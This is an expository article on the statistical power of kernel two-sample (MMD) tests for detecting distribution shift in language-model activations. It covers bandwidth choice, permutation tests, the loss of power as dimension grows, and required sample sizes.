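# Statistical power of distribution-shift tests on model activations

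## What a distribution-shift test on activations does

A distribution-shift test, which statisticians call a two-sample test, checks whether two batches of data come from the same distribution. Someone who runs a language model might use it to compare last month's prompts with today's. The test works on any data that can be represented as numbers, including a model's activations, which are the vectors inside the model at a given layer and token while it processes text. These vectors have thousands of coordinates, which makes it easy to build a test that rarely raises a false alarm but also rarely detects a real shift.

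### From prompts to a table

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector. Its length *d* is the model's width. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists widths of 896 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, 3,584 for the 7-billion-parameter one, and 4,096 for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

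A single prompt produces many such vectors. *Before the Choice* (2026) recorded 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each from Google's Gemma-4-31B at just one token of each prompt, the last before the answer. That is about a third of a million numbers per prompt. A two-sample test needs something smaller, so the tester picks one layer and one token. The last token of the prompt is a natural choice because its vector can draw on everything before it. Each prompt then supplies one row, and *n* prompts make a table with *n* rows and *d* columns. For example, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) stored activations for 4,614 mathematics examples across 28 layers of a model 3,584 wide. Picking one layer gives a table with 4,614 rows and 3,584 columns.

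Rows can also be tokens. The experiments in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) kept every real token from 256 text sequences, which gave about 31,000 rows of 1,024 numbers. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so these rows hold less information than the same number of independent rows would, and a test that assumes independence can have the wrong false-alarm rate.

### Why compare two tables

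If the model is frozen, a difference between two tables means that the inputs changed. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* did the reverse, using the same sequences at every measurement, so any difference came from the model. If the prompts and the model both change between batches, the test may well raise an alarm, but you can't tell from the alarm which change caused it. The two batches can also come from the same date. For example, *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compared the activations of a prompt's tokens with those of the response's tokens to look for signs that the model had made something up.

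*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things that can drift once a model is in use: prompts, user populations, the documents a system retrieves, model updates and adversarial use. There is direct evidence that changes in prompts can hurt performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models, by month, user group and location into 192 pairs of training and deployment conditions. Models they fine-tuned on the training condition lost, on average, 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models fine-tuned on the deployment condition. Another language model judged the comparisons, and a response can lose narrowly, so the 73% doesn't show how much worse the responses were. The models were also fairly small, at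 7 to 14 billion parameters. Still, the result is a good reason to want to know when prompts have changed.

The idea of testing a network's own representations predates current models. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) wrote that machine learning systems "fail silently" on unexpected inputs. The best detector they tried used a pretrained classifier to reduce the data's dimensionality, then ran two-sample tests on the result.

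### Batches and single inputs

Other activation monitors score one input at a time. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to recognise a chosen property, such as whether a request is harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as safety monitors, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) attributes their appeal to how little extra computation they need, since the model computes the activations anyway. An outlier detector flags inputs that are far from what the model usually receives.

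A shift test can detect a change even when every input looks normal on its own. For example, requests for medical advice might rise from a tenth of last month's prompts to a third of today's. A shift test is a poor tool for catching one bizarre prompt among 1,500, because a single prompt hardly affects a comparison of batches.

One practical use of such a test is detecting model extraction, in which an attacker queries a hosted model many times to train a copy. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) notes that the individual queries often look benign. It compares a reference sample of queries taken as normal with a target window of 1,500 new queries. The data are embeddings (one vector per text from a separate encoder) rather than activations, but the same reasoning applies. Across fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic, the test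 flagged every window made up entirely of attack queries and 0.3% of the benign windows. It flagged 93.7% of windows when a tenth of the queries were attacks, and 59.0% when a twentieth were. This share, the shifted fraction ρ, strongly affects how hard a shift is to detect. A competing detector based on each query's distance from the benign ones flagged 70.5% of windows at a twentieth, but it also flagged 14.2% of benign windows, so its higher detection rate came partly from flagging windows more readily.

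One can try to combine the two approaches by scoring every input in a window and comparing the scores. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) did this on image classifiers and found that single-input detectors can miss changes in a population. For example, a score of the classifier's uncertainty will miss a change that doesn't affect uncertainty. They tested only two fast scores because the more effective ones were too slow at that scale, so the result does not rule out that a better score would work.

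### Null hypothesis, level, power and p-value

The reference sample is drawn from a distribution *P* and the target window from a distribution *Q*. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q*, meaning nothing has shifted. The test computes a single number from the two tables, the test statistic, which tends to be larger the more *P* and *Q* differ. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the test rejects the null hypothesis and reports a shift.

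The level, α, is the probability of a false alarm when nothing has shifted, and testers usually set it at 0.05. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when a given shift has occurred. The tester chooses the level, but power depends on *P*, *Q* and the sample size, so a power of 0.8 is meaningful only for a stated shift and sample size.

The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu et al., 2020) describes the test procedure in four steps: choose α, compute the statistic, compute the p-value, and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α. A large p-value does not prove that there was no shift, because a test with little power usually returns a large p-value even when the distribution has shifted.

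### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

With one column of numbers, a tester could compare two averages and be done. With 4,096 columns and no idea where the change might lie, a common approach is to compare the rows with one another. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two data points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, here in the form that Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, use:

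$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

Here ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the straight-line distance between the points. Identical points score 1, and the score drops towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it drops. Points γ apart score 0.37, and points 3γ apart score about 0.0001. Scores for different points are all close to 0 when γ is tiny and all close to 1 when it is enormous.

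The median heuristic sets γ to the median distance between pairs of points, so that the kernel value for a typical pair is not close to 0 or 1. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, report that it often works well but fails when *P* and *Q* differ on a scale other than that of their overall variation. A bandwidth copied from a paper can also be wrong if the paper uses a different formula. Many authors write 2σ² in place of γ², and Bar-Shalom and colleagues set 2σ² to the unsquared median distance. If the median distance is 100, their rule gives a γ of 10 rather than 100.

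The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns these similarities into a distance between distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give this unbiased estimate of its square, for *m* reference points *x* and *n* target points *y*:

$$\mathrm{MMD}_u^2=S_{xx}+S_{yy}-2\,S_{xy}$$

Here *S_xx* is the average similarity between two different points in the reference sample, *x_i* and *x_j* with *i* ≠ *j*. *S_yy* is the same average for the target window, and *S_xy* is the average similarity over all *mn* pairs of a reference point and a target point. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the terms roughly cancel. If the distributions differ, points are less similar across the samples than within them on average, so the total is positive.

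The condition *i* ≠ *j* excludes each point's comparison with itself, which always scores 1 and would inflate the estimate. Without these self-comparisons, the estimate can be negative, which means that the samples look very similar. A biased version keeps the self-comparisons and is never negative. Reddi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in power between the two versions.

The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean under *P* and its mean under *Q*, across all functions in a particular class of smooth functions. Energy distance is closely related but uses plain distances between points instead of kernel similarities.

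### MMD² by hand

Suppose the reference sample is 0, 1, 2 and the target window is 3, 4, 5. Across the fifteen pairs of these six numbers, the median distance is 2, so γ = 2 and two points at distance *t* get a score of exp(−*t*²/4).

| Distance | Kernel score | Pairs within reference | Pairs within target | Pairs across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.779 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
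| 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average within the reference sample is (0.779 + 0.779 + 0.368) / 3 = 0.642. The target window has the same spacing and so the same average. The nine pairs across the samples average 0.208. The estimate is therefore

0.642 + 0.642 − 2 × 0.208 = 0.868.

The tester cannot judge whether 0.868 is large from the number alone. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant, so a larger value may reflect only the kernel's scale. The tester also needs to know which values occur by chance with this kernel and these data.

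### The permutation test

A permutation test finds out by shuffling the sample labels:

1. Compute MMD² on the two samples as they stand.
2. Pool all *m* + *n* points and shuffle them. Call the first *m* the reference sample and the rest the target window.
3. Compute MMD² again with the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 2,000.
5. Take the share of arrangements, the original included, whose MMD² is at least as large as the original's. This share is the p-value. Raise the alarm if it is below α.

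If *P* = *Q*, the labels carry no information, and the original arrangement is as likely as any shuffle. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this interchangeability gives the test its exact level, with no assumption about the shape of the distributions. The rows must be independent, however. The shuffles also take less computation than they might seem to, because the computer calculates the kernel scores once and each shuffle only moves them between the three averages.

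Six points are few enough to try every arrangement. There are 20 ways to choose the three points in the reference sample, but only ten distinct splits, because swapping the two samples leaves MMD² unchanged. The original split has the highest value, 0.868. The next highest is 0.242, and the lowest, −0.433, comes from comparing the even numbers with the odd ones. The ten values average to zero, as they should for an unbiased estimate when the labels are arbitrary. Two of the 20 arrangements reach 0.868, the original and the same split with the samples swapped, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

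The test does not reject at a level of 0.05, even though the two samples do not overlap. With three points on each side, the lowest possible p-value is 2 in 20, or 0.1, because two of the 20 arrangements tie for the most extreme result. Moving the target window further away does not change this, so the test has zero power against every shift. With four points on each side, the lowest possible p-value falls to 2 in 70, or about 0.03, and the test can reject.

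### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives the Gaussian and Matérn kernels as examples. The linear kernel, which is the dot product of two points, is not characteristic because its MMD compares only the two means. Gretton and colleagues mention that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but different kurtosis, which is roughly the weight of their tails.

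The MMD test with a characteristic kernel is consistent, which means that its power against any fixed shift approaches 1 as both samples grow without limit. This guarantee covers only the limit. The earlier test on six numbers used a Gaussian kernel, which is characteristic, and detected nothing. Gretton and colleagues show that at any fixed sample size, however large, no two-sample test can guarantee good power without assumptions about the shift. To show this, they draw *m*² points from any *P* and let *Q* be the distribution that picks one of those points at random. *Q* can produce only those values, so it is plainly different from a continuous *P*. Yet *m* draws from *Q* will, more often than not, contain no repeats, and *m* draws without repeats are indistinguishable from a fresh sample from *P*.

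Tests that use characteristic kernels are all consistent but, as Sutherland and colleagues stress, they differ in power on finite samples. So a tester has to measure power for the shifts that matter. The standard way is to simulate the test many times, each time drawing samples of the planned size from a chosen *P* and *Q* that differ. The fraction of runs that end in an alarm estimates the power. Reddi and colleagues did this with data of increasing dimension and found that power fell.

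## Why power falls as dimension grows

Reddi and colleagues disputed a belief once held by many researchers, that kernel tests and the closely related distance-based tests keep their power in high dimensions. Gábor Székely, a co-inventor of the energy distance, had written in a 2014 tutorial that a related test had very good power "especially for high dimensions". Reddi and colleagues argued that people had confused the error in estimating the MMD with the difficulty of telling it from zero, and that many simulations had used shifts that grew with the dimension.

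### Estimating the MMD and telling it from zero

Gretton and colleagues proved that the error in estimating MMD² shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*, whatever the dimension. But a test checks whether MMD² is above zero, so the error must be small compared with MMD² itself. If MMD² falls as dimension grows, the test can lose power even though the error bound stays the same.

Reddi and colleagues point out that the MMD is easy to estimate but hard to tell from zero. For the mean of a Gaussian, testing is easier than estimation, and intuition from this simpler problem probably added to the confusion. Suppose you have *n* points from a Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions, with variance σ² in each coordinate. If you estimate the mean, the expected squared error is *d*σ²/*n*. If you only test whether the mean is zero, you can detect a mean whose squared length is of order √*d* σ²/*n*, which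 is much smaller.

More accurate estimates do not necessarily prevent the loss of power. Reddi and colleagues also simulated distance correlation, which is used to test whether two sets of variables are independent. An unbiased version gave more accurate values than the standard one, but its power fell with dimension in the same way.

### Fair alternatives

To study how power changes with dimension, you have to choose a shift for each dimension *d*. Let *P* be a Gaussian centred at the origin with variance 1 in every coordinate, and let *Q* be the same Gaussian with a different mean. If the mean of *Q* is 1 in one dimension, then in *d* dimensions it could be (1, 0, …, 0) or (1, 1, …, 1), and both seem like natural extensions.

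Different choices of shift give very different results. Gretton and colleagues used a shift of (1, 1, …, 1) in one 2012 paper and found that dimension had little effect on power. In another paper that year, they used (1, 0, …, 0), and power fell quickly. Reddi and colleagues note that neither paper justified its choice, and that a suitable sequence of shifts can make power rise, stay flat or fall.

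Their proposal is to hold the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant. This is the average, over draws from *P*, of the logarithm of how much more likely each draw is under *P* than under *Q*. It measures how much evidence a single data point gives to someone who knows both distributions. A fair alternative is a sequence of shifts whose KL divergence stays the same as dimension grows. For two Gaussians that differ by a mean shift δ and have the same variance σ² in every coordinate,

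$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With σ = 1, the shift (1, 0, …, 0) has a divergence of 0.5 in every dimension, so it is fair for comparing power across dimensions. The shift (1, 1, …, 1) has a divergence of *d*/2, which grows with dimension and reaches 2,048 when *d* = 4,096. The divergence depends on the length of the shift, not on how many coordinates it changes, so moving all 4,096 coordinates by 1/64 each is as fair as moving one coordinate by 1. Zakharov and colleagues spread a shift of fixed length evenly in this way in their simulations, which ranged from 2 to 2,500 dimensions.

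A fair alternative calibrates simulations but doesn't predict how real shifts behave in wider models. If a change of topic moves more coordinates in a wide model than in a narrow one, each by the same amount, δ gets longer and the shift may become easier to detect.

Reddi and colleagues ran the MMD test against fair alternatives with a range of bandwidths, from far below the median heuristic's choice to far above it:

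- **Gaussian data, Gaussian kernel.** The mean moved by (1, 0, …, 0). Power fell with dimension at every bandwidth from 1 to *d*. The median heuristic, which picks a bandwidth of order √*d*, did as well as any.
- **Laplace data, Laplace kernel.** Laplace distributions have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians. Power again fell at every bandwidth, but this time the median heuristic was not the best choice. Bandwidths of *d* and *d*² did better.
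- **Gaussian data with a change in variance.** One coordinate had variance 4 under *P* and 1 under *Q*, and the means were equal. Power fell at every bandwidth here too.

### How MMD² depends on dimension and bandwidth

Reddi and colleagues then calculated the population MMD², which is the value the estimate would approach with unlimited data. For the Gaussian mean shift it is approximately

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\gamma^2\,(1+2\sigma^2/\gamma^2)^{d/2+1}}$$

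These constants are for the kernel exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2γ²), so γ here is the bandwidth in the earlier kernel formula divided by √2. The median heuristic sets that earlier bandwidth to the median distance between points, which is about σ√(2*d*), so γ is about σ√*d*.

The exponent *d*/2 comes from the coordinates that did not change. The average similarity between two points from the same distribution is (1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(−*d*/2), because every coordinate adds some distance and so multiplies the similarity by a factor below 1. The shift lowers the similarity across samples by a small fraction, about ‖δ‖²/(2γ² + 4σ²). MMD² is twice the product of the average similarity and this fraction. If only one of 4,096 coordinates shifts, the other 4,095 still reduce MMD².

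How fast this happens depends on the bandwidth:

- **Too small.** If γ grows more slowly than √*d*, MMD² falls exponentially in a power of *d*.
- **Median heuristic.** If γ = σ√*d*, the factor (1 + 2/*d*)^(*d*/2) settles near *e*, or 2.72, and MMD² falls as 1/*d*. No other choice of γ gives a slower decline.
- **Too large.** If γ = σ*d*^(1/2+ε) for some positive ε, MMD² falls as 1/*d*^(1+2ε). This is faster than 1/*d* but still polynomial, so overshooting costs much less than undershooting.

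The approximation gives these values for σ = ‖δ‖ = 1:

| Dimension *d* | γ = *d*^(1/4) (too small) | γ = √*d* (median heuristic) | γ = *d*^(3/4) (too large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 768 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4,096 | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The KL divergence is 0.5 in every row.

The Laplace example has a similar formula:

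$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma\gamma\,(1+\sigma/\gamma)^{d}}$$

Here the exponent is *d* and the ratio is σ/γ rather than its square, so γ has to grow as fast as *d* to keep the bracketed term, raised to that power, bounded. The median heuristic sets γ to about σ√*d*, so MMD² falls exponentially in √*d*. At *d* = 4,096 with σ = ‖δ‖ = 1, the formula gives an MMD² of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ for γ = √*d* and 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for γ = *d*.

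The reason seems to be that the kernel and the bandwidth rule use different distances. In the derivation, the Laplace kernel sums the absolute differences across coordinates, and that sum grows as *d*. The median heuristic uses straight-line distance, which grows only as √*d*. Using the median of the summed differences instead would give a bandwidth of the right order. So a tester who changes the kernel should check that the bandwidth rule uses the same distance as the kernel.

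### The noise shrinks too

Power depends on the ratio of MMD² to the values that arise by chance. Both shrink as dimension grows, so smaller MMD² values in these tables do not by themselves show a loss of power.

The squared distance between two points from the same isotropic Gaussian is a sum of *d* terms, with a mean of 2*d*σ² and a standard deviation of σ²√(8*d*). At *d* = 4,096 with σ = 1, the mean is 8,192 and the standard deviation is 181, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. A mean shift of length 1 raises the average squared distance between points from different samples from 8,192 to 8,193.

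With the median heuristic, a typical pair has a kernel score of about exp(−1), and the exponent varies by only about 2% from pair to pair. The exponential curve is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so the kernel score is nearly linear in squared distance, with a slope that depends on γ. A larger γ makes the line flatter, which shrinks the effect of the shift and the chance variation by the same factor.

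Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, analyzed how dimension *d* affects the power of a fast version of the MMD test. When the kernel bandwidth γ is at least of order √*d*, the population MMD² and the standard deviation of the kernel term in their statistic are both proportional to 1/γ². Their ratio therefore doesn't depend on the bandwidth, and for a fixed shift it falls as 1/√*d*. In simulations, bandwidths of √*d*, *d*^(3/4) and *d* all gave the same decline.

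Even a bandwidth below the median heuristic's choice can be harmless. For the Gaussian mean shift, one can calculate the MMD² and its variance under the null hypothesis exactly. At *d* = 4,096, cutting the bandwidth to a quarter of the heuristic's choice makes MMD² about 190,000 times smaller but lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by only 5%. The ratio falls sharply at smaller bandwidths, to a little under half its best value at an eighth of the heuristic's choice and about a hundred-thousandth of it at a sixteenth.

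This insensitivity to large bandwidths applies to mean shifts. In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) simulated Gaussians that differed in covariance and found that the bandwidth did affect power. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) reports that the standard MMD test can detect differences in higher moments with the ideal bandwidth but is fragile in practice.

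### How many points a test needs

The straight-line approximation also makes it possible to work out the sample size. If the kernel only rescales squared distances, the MMD estimate is a constant times an estimate of ‖δ‖², which is close to

$$T=\lVert\bar{x}-\bar{y}\rVert^2-\frac{2d\sigma^2}{n}$$

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the means of the two samples and each sample has *n* points. The subtraction removes the squared distance that the two sample means would have by chance.

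Under the null hypothesis that nothing has shifted, each coordinate of *x̄* − *ȳ* has mean 0 and variance 2σ²/*n*. Its square has variance 2(2σ²/*n*)² = 8σ⁴/*n*². *T* is the sum of these squares over *d* independent coordinates, so its variance is 8*d*σ⁴/*n*² and its standard deviation is σ²√(8*d*)/*n*.

If the mean has shifted by δ, the average of *T* is ‖δ‖². Dividing the signal by the null noise gives

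$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{null noise}}\approx\frac{n\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{8d}}$$

The sample size *n* must grow as √*d* to keep this ratio constant against a fair alternative, so 64 times as many coordinates require about eight times as many points. Against the alternative (1, 1, …, 1), the ratio instead improves with dimension, because the signal grows as *d* and the noise only as √*d*.

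A power calculation needs one more term, because a real shift also makes *T* more variable. The chance error in *x̄* − *ȳ* can point along δ or against it, which stretches or shortens the measured difference. This adds 8σ²‖δ‖²/*n* to the variance. For σ = ‖δ‖ = 1, the variance under the alternative is

$$\frac{8d}{n^2}+\frac{8}{n}$$

At a level of 0.05, the test raises an alarm when *T* is more than 1.645 null standard deviations above zero. If *T* is roughly Gaussian, the power is

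$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-1.645\sqrt{8d}/n}{\sqrt{8d/n^2+8/n}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *z*. This is the formula of Ramdas and colleagues in their 2015 paper, for the special case of equal variances and a shift of one standard deviation. For a power of 0.8, the expression in brackets must be 0.842. Solving for *n* and rounding up gives the second column below.

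| Dimension *d* | Points per sample, MMD test | Points per sample, linear-time MMD test | Points per sample if the direction is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 65 | about 3,200 | 13 |
| 768 | 204 | about 38,000 | 13 |
| 4,096 | 459 | about 203,000 | 13 |

The third column is for the fast test in the 2014 paper. It splits the data into small groups and compares points only within each group. Its running time therefore grows as *n* rather than *n*², but it leaves out most of the comparisons. The power formula in that paper implies that *n* must grow as *d*, not as √*d*. A tester with a few thousand activation vectors should compute the full statistic.

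The required sample size is inversely proportional to the squared length of the shift. It is 459 when the mean moves by one standard deviation, 1,834 when it moves by half a standard deviation, and about 45,800 when it moves by a tenth.

These numbers come from a calculation under a Gaussian approximation, with independent rows and the same variance in every direction. Simulations support the scaling. In one experiment in the 2015 paper, Ramdas and colleagues set *n* = *d* and raised both from 40 to 200, keeping the length of the shift fixed relative to the noise. The full test's power rose, as expected if it needs only √*d* points, and the linear-time test's power stayed flat, as expected if it needs *d* points. This held for Gaussian, Laplace, beta and mixture distributions. Each setting had only 100 repetitions, too few to detect small deviations from the formula.

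The Gaussian approximation can fail in other settings. *A High-dimensional Convergence Theorem for U-statistics with Applications to Kernel-based Testing* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that in high dimensions the MMD estimate can have a skewed distribution, with a larger variance than classical fixed-dimension theory predicts. In the equal-variance case above, the skew is mild. Under the null hypothesis, *T* is a shifted and rescaled chi-squared variable with *d* degrees of freedom, and its skewness is 0.35 at *d* = 64 and 0.04 at *d* = 4,096. Allowing for the skew at *d* = 64 raises the earlier figure of 65 by two or three points. Skew matters more when a few directions hold most of the variance, as they may in real activations. A permutation test would still have the right false-alarm rate then, but the power formula would be less accurate.

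### What it is worth to know the direction

The last column of the table stays at 13 in every dimension because it assumes the tester knows the direction of δ. The tester can then project every point onto that direction and compare two averages in one dimension, so the other coordinates (4,095 of them when the dimension is 4,096) don't affect the test. The difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/*n*, and a one-sided test needs *n* = 2(1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 12.4 points, which rounds up to 13.

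A fair alternative holds KL divergence constant as *d* grows, so the problem stays equally hard for someone who knows both distributions and therefore knows which direction to test. The MMD test is run without this information, so it adds up differences over all *d* directions, all but one of which contribute only noise. At *d* = 4,096, the test therefore needs 446 extra points per sample.

In general, a better test cannot avoid this loss of power. Ramdas and colleagues (2015) prove a matching lower bound for Gaussian data with equal variances. If the shift has a known length but could point in any direction, then for large *d* no test can guarantee more power than the formula above gives, constants included. They also show that the Gaussian-kernel MMD test and the energy distance test have the same power against mean shifts as a specialised high-dimensional test that compares only means.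 The proof requires a bandwidth that grows faster than the median heuristic's, but the median heuristic did equally well in their simulations. So the ability to detect other kinds of shift does not reduce power against mean shifts here, and replacing the kernel with a test for means would not lower the 459.

The bound is for the worst direction, though, so a tester who knows or guesses something about where the shift lies can need fewer points. Without that, the bound still applies. For example, a test that checks each coordinate separately can beat the MMD test when the whole shift is in one coordinate, but it will do badly when the same shift is spread thinly over thousands.

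### Shifts that leave the mean unchanged

The √*d* rule applies to mean shifts, and other shifts can be much harder to detect. In the example where one coordinate's variance changed from 4 to 1, the calculations of Reddi and colleagues imply that MMD² with the median heuristic falls as 1/*d*², compared with 1/*d* for a mean shift. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows more generally that detecting differences in higher moments requires the sample to grow faster relative to the dimension.

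*Bellman Contraction under MMD* includes an extreme case in its simulations, which use 100 points per sample in up to 64 dimensions. In this case, *P* and *Q* occupy alternate corners of a cube, in a checkerboard pattern, and have the same mean. In 16 dimensions each distribution is spread over 32,768 corners, so a sample of 100 points covers very few of them. None of the kernels tested, which were based on powers of the distance between points, detected the difference in 16 or more dimensions.

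## What a standard kernel can detect in real activations

The checkerboard example is an extreme case of a general pattern. Yan and Zhang calculated which differences an MMD test can detect when the dimension *d* and the total sample size *N* grow together and the kernel has a median-scale bandwidth. If *N* grows more slowly than √*d*, the test can detect only differences in the means and in the total variance (the sum of the variances of all coordinates). If *N* grows faster than √*d* but more slowly than *d*^(3/2), it can also detect differences in the covariances. Detecting differences in higher moments, such as skewness, requires *N* to grow faster still.

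This result assumes that the data vary in many directions and that no direction dominates. Real activations may violate both assumptions. One violation can make shifts easier to detect, and the other can make them much harder to detect.

### Why the kernel becomes nearly linear

Yan and Zhang write the kernel as a function of the squared distance per coordinate:

$$k(x,y)=f\!\left(\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{d}\right)$$

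The median heuristic sets the bandwidth in proportion to √*d*, so *f* does not change as *d* grows. If every coordinate has variance 1, the Gaussian kernel corresponds to *f*(*t*) = exp(−*t*/2).

Let τ be the average of ‖*x* − *y*‖²/*d*, and let ε be the amount by which a particular pair of points deviates from it. Distances concentrate in high dimensions, so ε is small, of order 1/√*d*. A Taylor expansion around τ gives

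$$f(\tau+\varepsilon)=f(\tau)+f'(\tau)\,\varepsilon+\tfrac{1}{2}f''(\tau)\,\varepsilon^2+\tfrac{1}{6}f'''(\tau)\,\varepsilon^3+\dots$$

Each term adds something different to MMD². The constant terms combine to

$$f(\tau_P)+f(\tau_Q)-2f(\tau_{PQ})$$

where τ_P and τ_Q are the averages within each distribution and τ_PQ is the average across them. The averages within a distribution depend only on its total variance. The average across also includes the squared distance between the two means. For the Gaussian kernel, the expression is zero only if the means and the total variances both match.

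The linear term averages to zero, but it accounts for most of the chance variation in the estimate. This noise has a standard deviation of order 1/(*N*√*d*), and the test cannot detect a signal much smaller than that.

The quadratic term adds a signal when the covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q differ. If the means and total variances match, the signal is

$$\frac{2f''(\tau)\,\lVert\Sigma_P-\Sigma_Q\rVert_F^2}{d^2}$$

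where the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries. If no direction dominates the variance, this sum is at most of order *d*, so the signal is at most of order 1/*d*. Dividing by the noise gives *N*/√*d*, which is why *N* has to keep up with √*d*. Differences in third and fourth moments add a signal of order 1/*d*² at most, and dividing by the noise gives *N*/*d*^(3/2). Fifth and sixth moments need *N* to keep up with *d*^(7/2).

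Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, found a matching result for the energy distance. When the dimension grew and the sample size stayed fixed, it could detect only differences in means and total variance.

### Growth rates are not cut-offs

√*d* and *d*^(3/2) describe how fast the required sample size grows with dimension. For *d* = 4,096, they equal 64 and 262,144, but the actual sample sizes at which covariances and higher moments become detectable also depend on constants that vary with the shift.

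Applying Yan and Zhang's approximations to specific shifts shows the rough size of the constants. The table assumes a Gaussian kernel with its bandwidth set by the median heuristic, a significance level of 0.05, and a reference distribution with independent coordinates of variance 1.

| Difference between *P* and *Q* | Required growth of *N* | Points per sample for a power of 0.8 at *d* = 4,096 |
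|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate's variance is a quarter larger | none | about 10 |
| The mean moves by one standard deviation | √*d* | 459 |
| Neighbouring coordinates have a correlation of 0.7, those two apart 0.49, and so on | √*d* | about 570 |
| Coordinates are Poisson instead of Gaussian, with the same mean and variance | *d*^(3/2) | about 4.3 million |

The test for correlations has a power of 0.07 with 32 points per sample (64 in total), barely above its false-alarm rate. The power against the Poisson shift is about 0.06 with 262,144 points in total.

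Yan and Zhang simulated smaller versions of the last two rows. With 800 dimensions, the measured power against the correlation shift followed their formula for samples of about 30 to 570 points. With 50 dimensions, the test had almost no power against the Poisson shift at the smaller sample sizes, as their theory predicts.

According to Yan and Zhang's formula, halving the median heuristic's bandwidth quadruples the signal-to-noise ratio for a covariance change. For the correlations in the table, that would cut the number of points needed from about 570 to about 140.

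A tester with a few thousand prompts may therefore be able to detect moderate changes in means, total variance and broad correlations. If the activations resemble the data this theory assumes, the test will miss a change confined to the shape of each coordinate's distribution.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, instead assume that the data lie on or near a smooth surface whose intrinsic dimension *s* is much smaller than *d*. For example, photographs of one object from different angles each have thousands of pixels, but the angle alone determines every pixel's value.

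They measure the size of a shift by the squared divergence Δ₂, which is the squared difference between the two densities, added up over the surface. With *n* points in total, the test can detect a shift when Δ₂ is larger than a constant times

$$n^{-2\beta/(s+4\beta)}$$

Here β, which can be at most 2, describes how smoothly the densities vary. The number of coordinates *d* does not appear.

This is because Cheng and Xie use a small bandwidth γ, so the kernel compares each point only with nearby points. On an *s*-dimensional surface, the share of points within distance γ of a given point is proportional to γ^*s*, regardless of how many dimensions the surrounding space has. MMD² is then about γ^*s* Δ₂, and their bound on the noise is about √(γ^*s*/*n*). MMD² exceeds the noise if *n*γ^*s*Δ₂² is large enough, which favours a larger γ. But γ^β must stay small compared with √Δ₂, or the kernel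 will average over regions where the densities change. Taking the largest γ that satisfies this condition gives the rate above.

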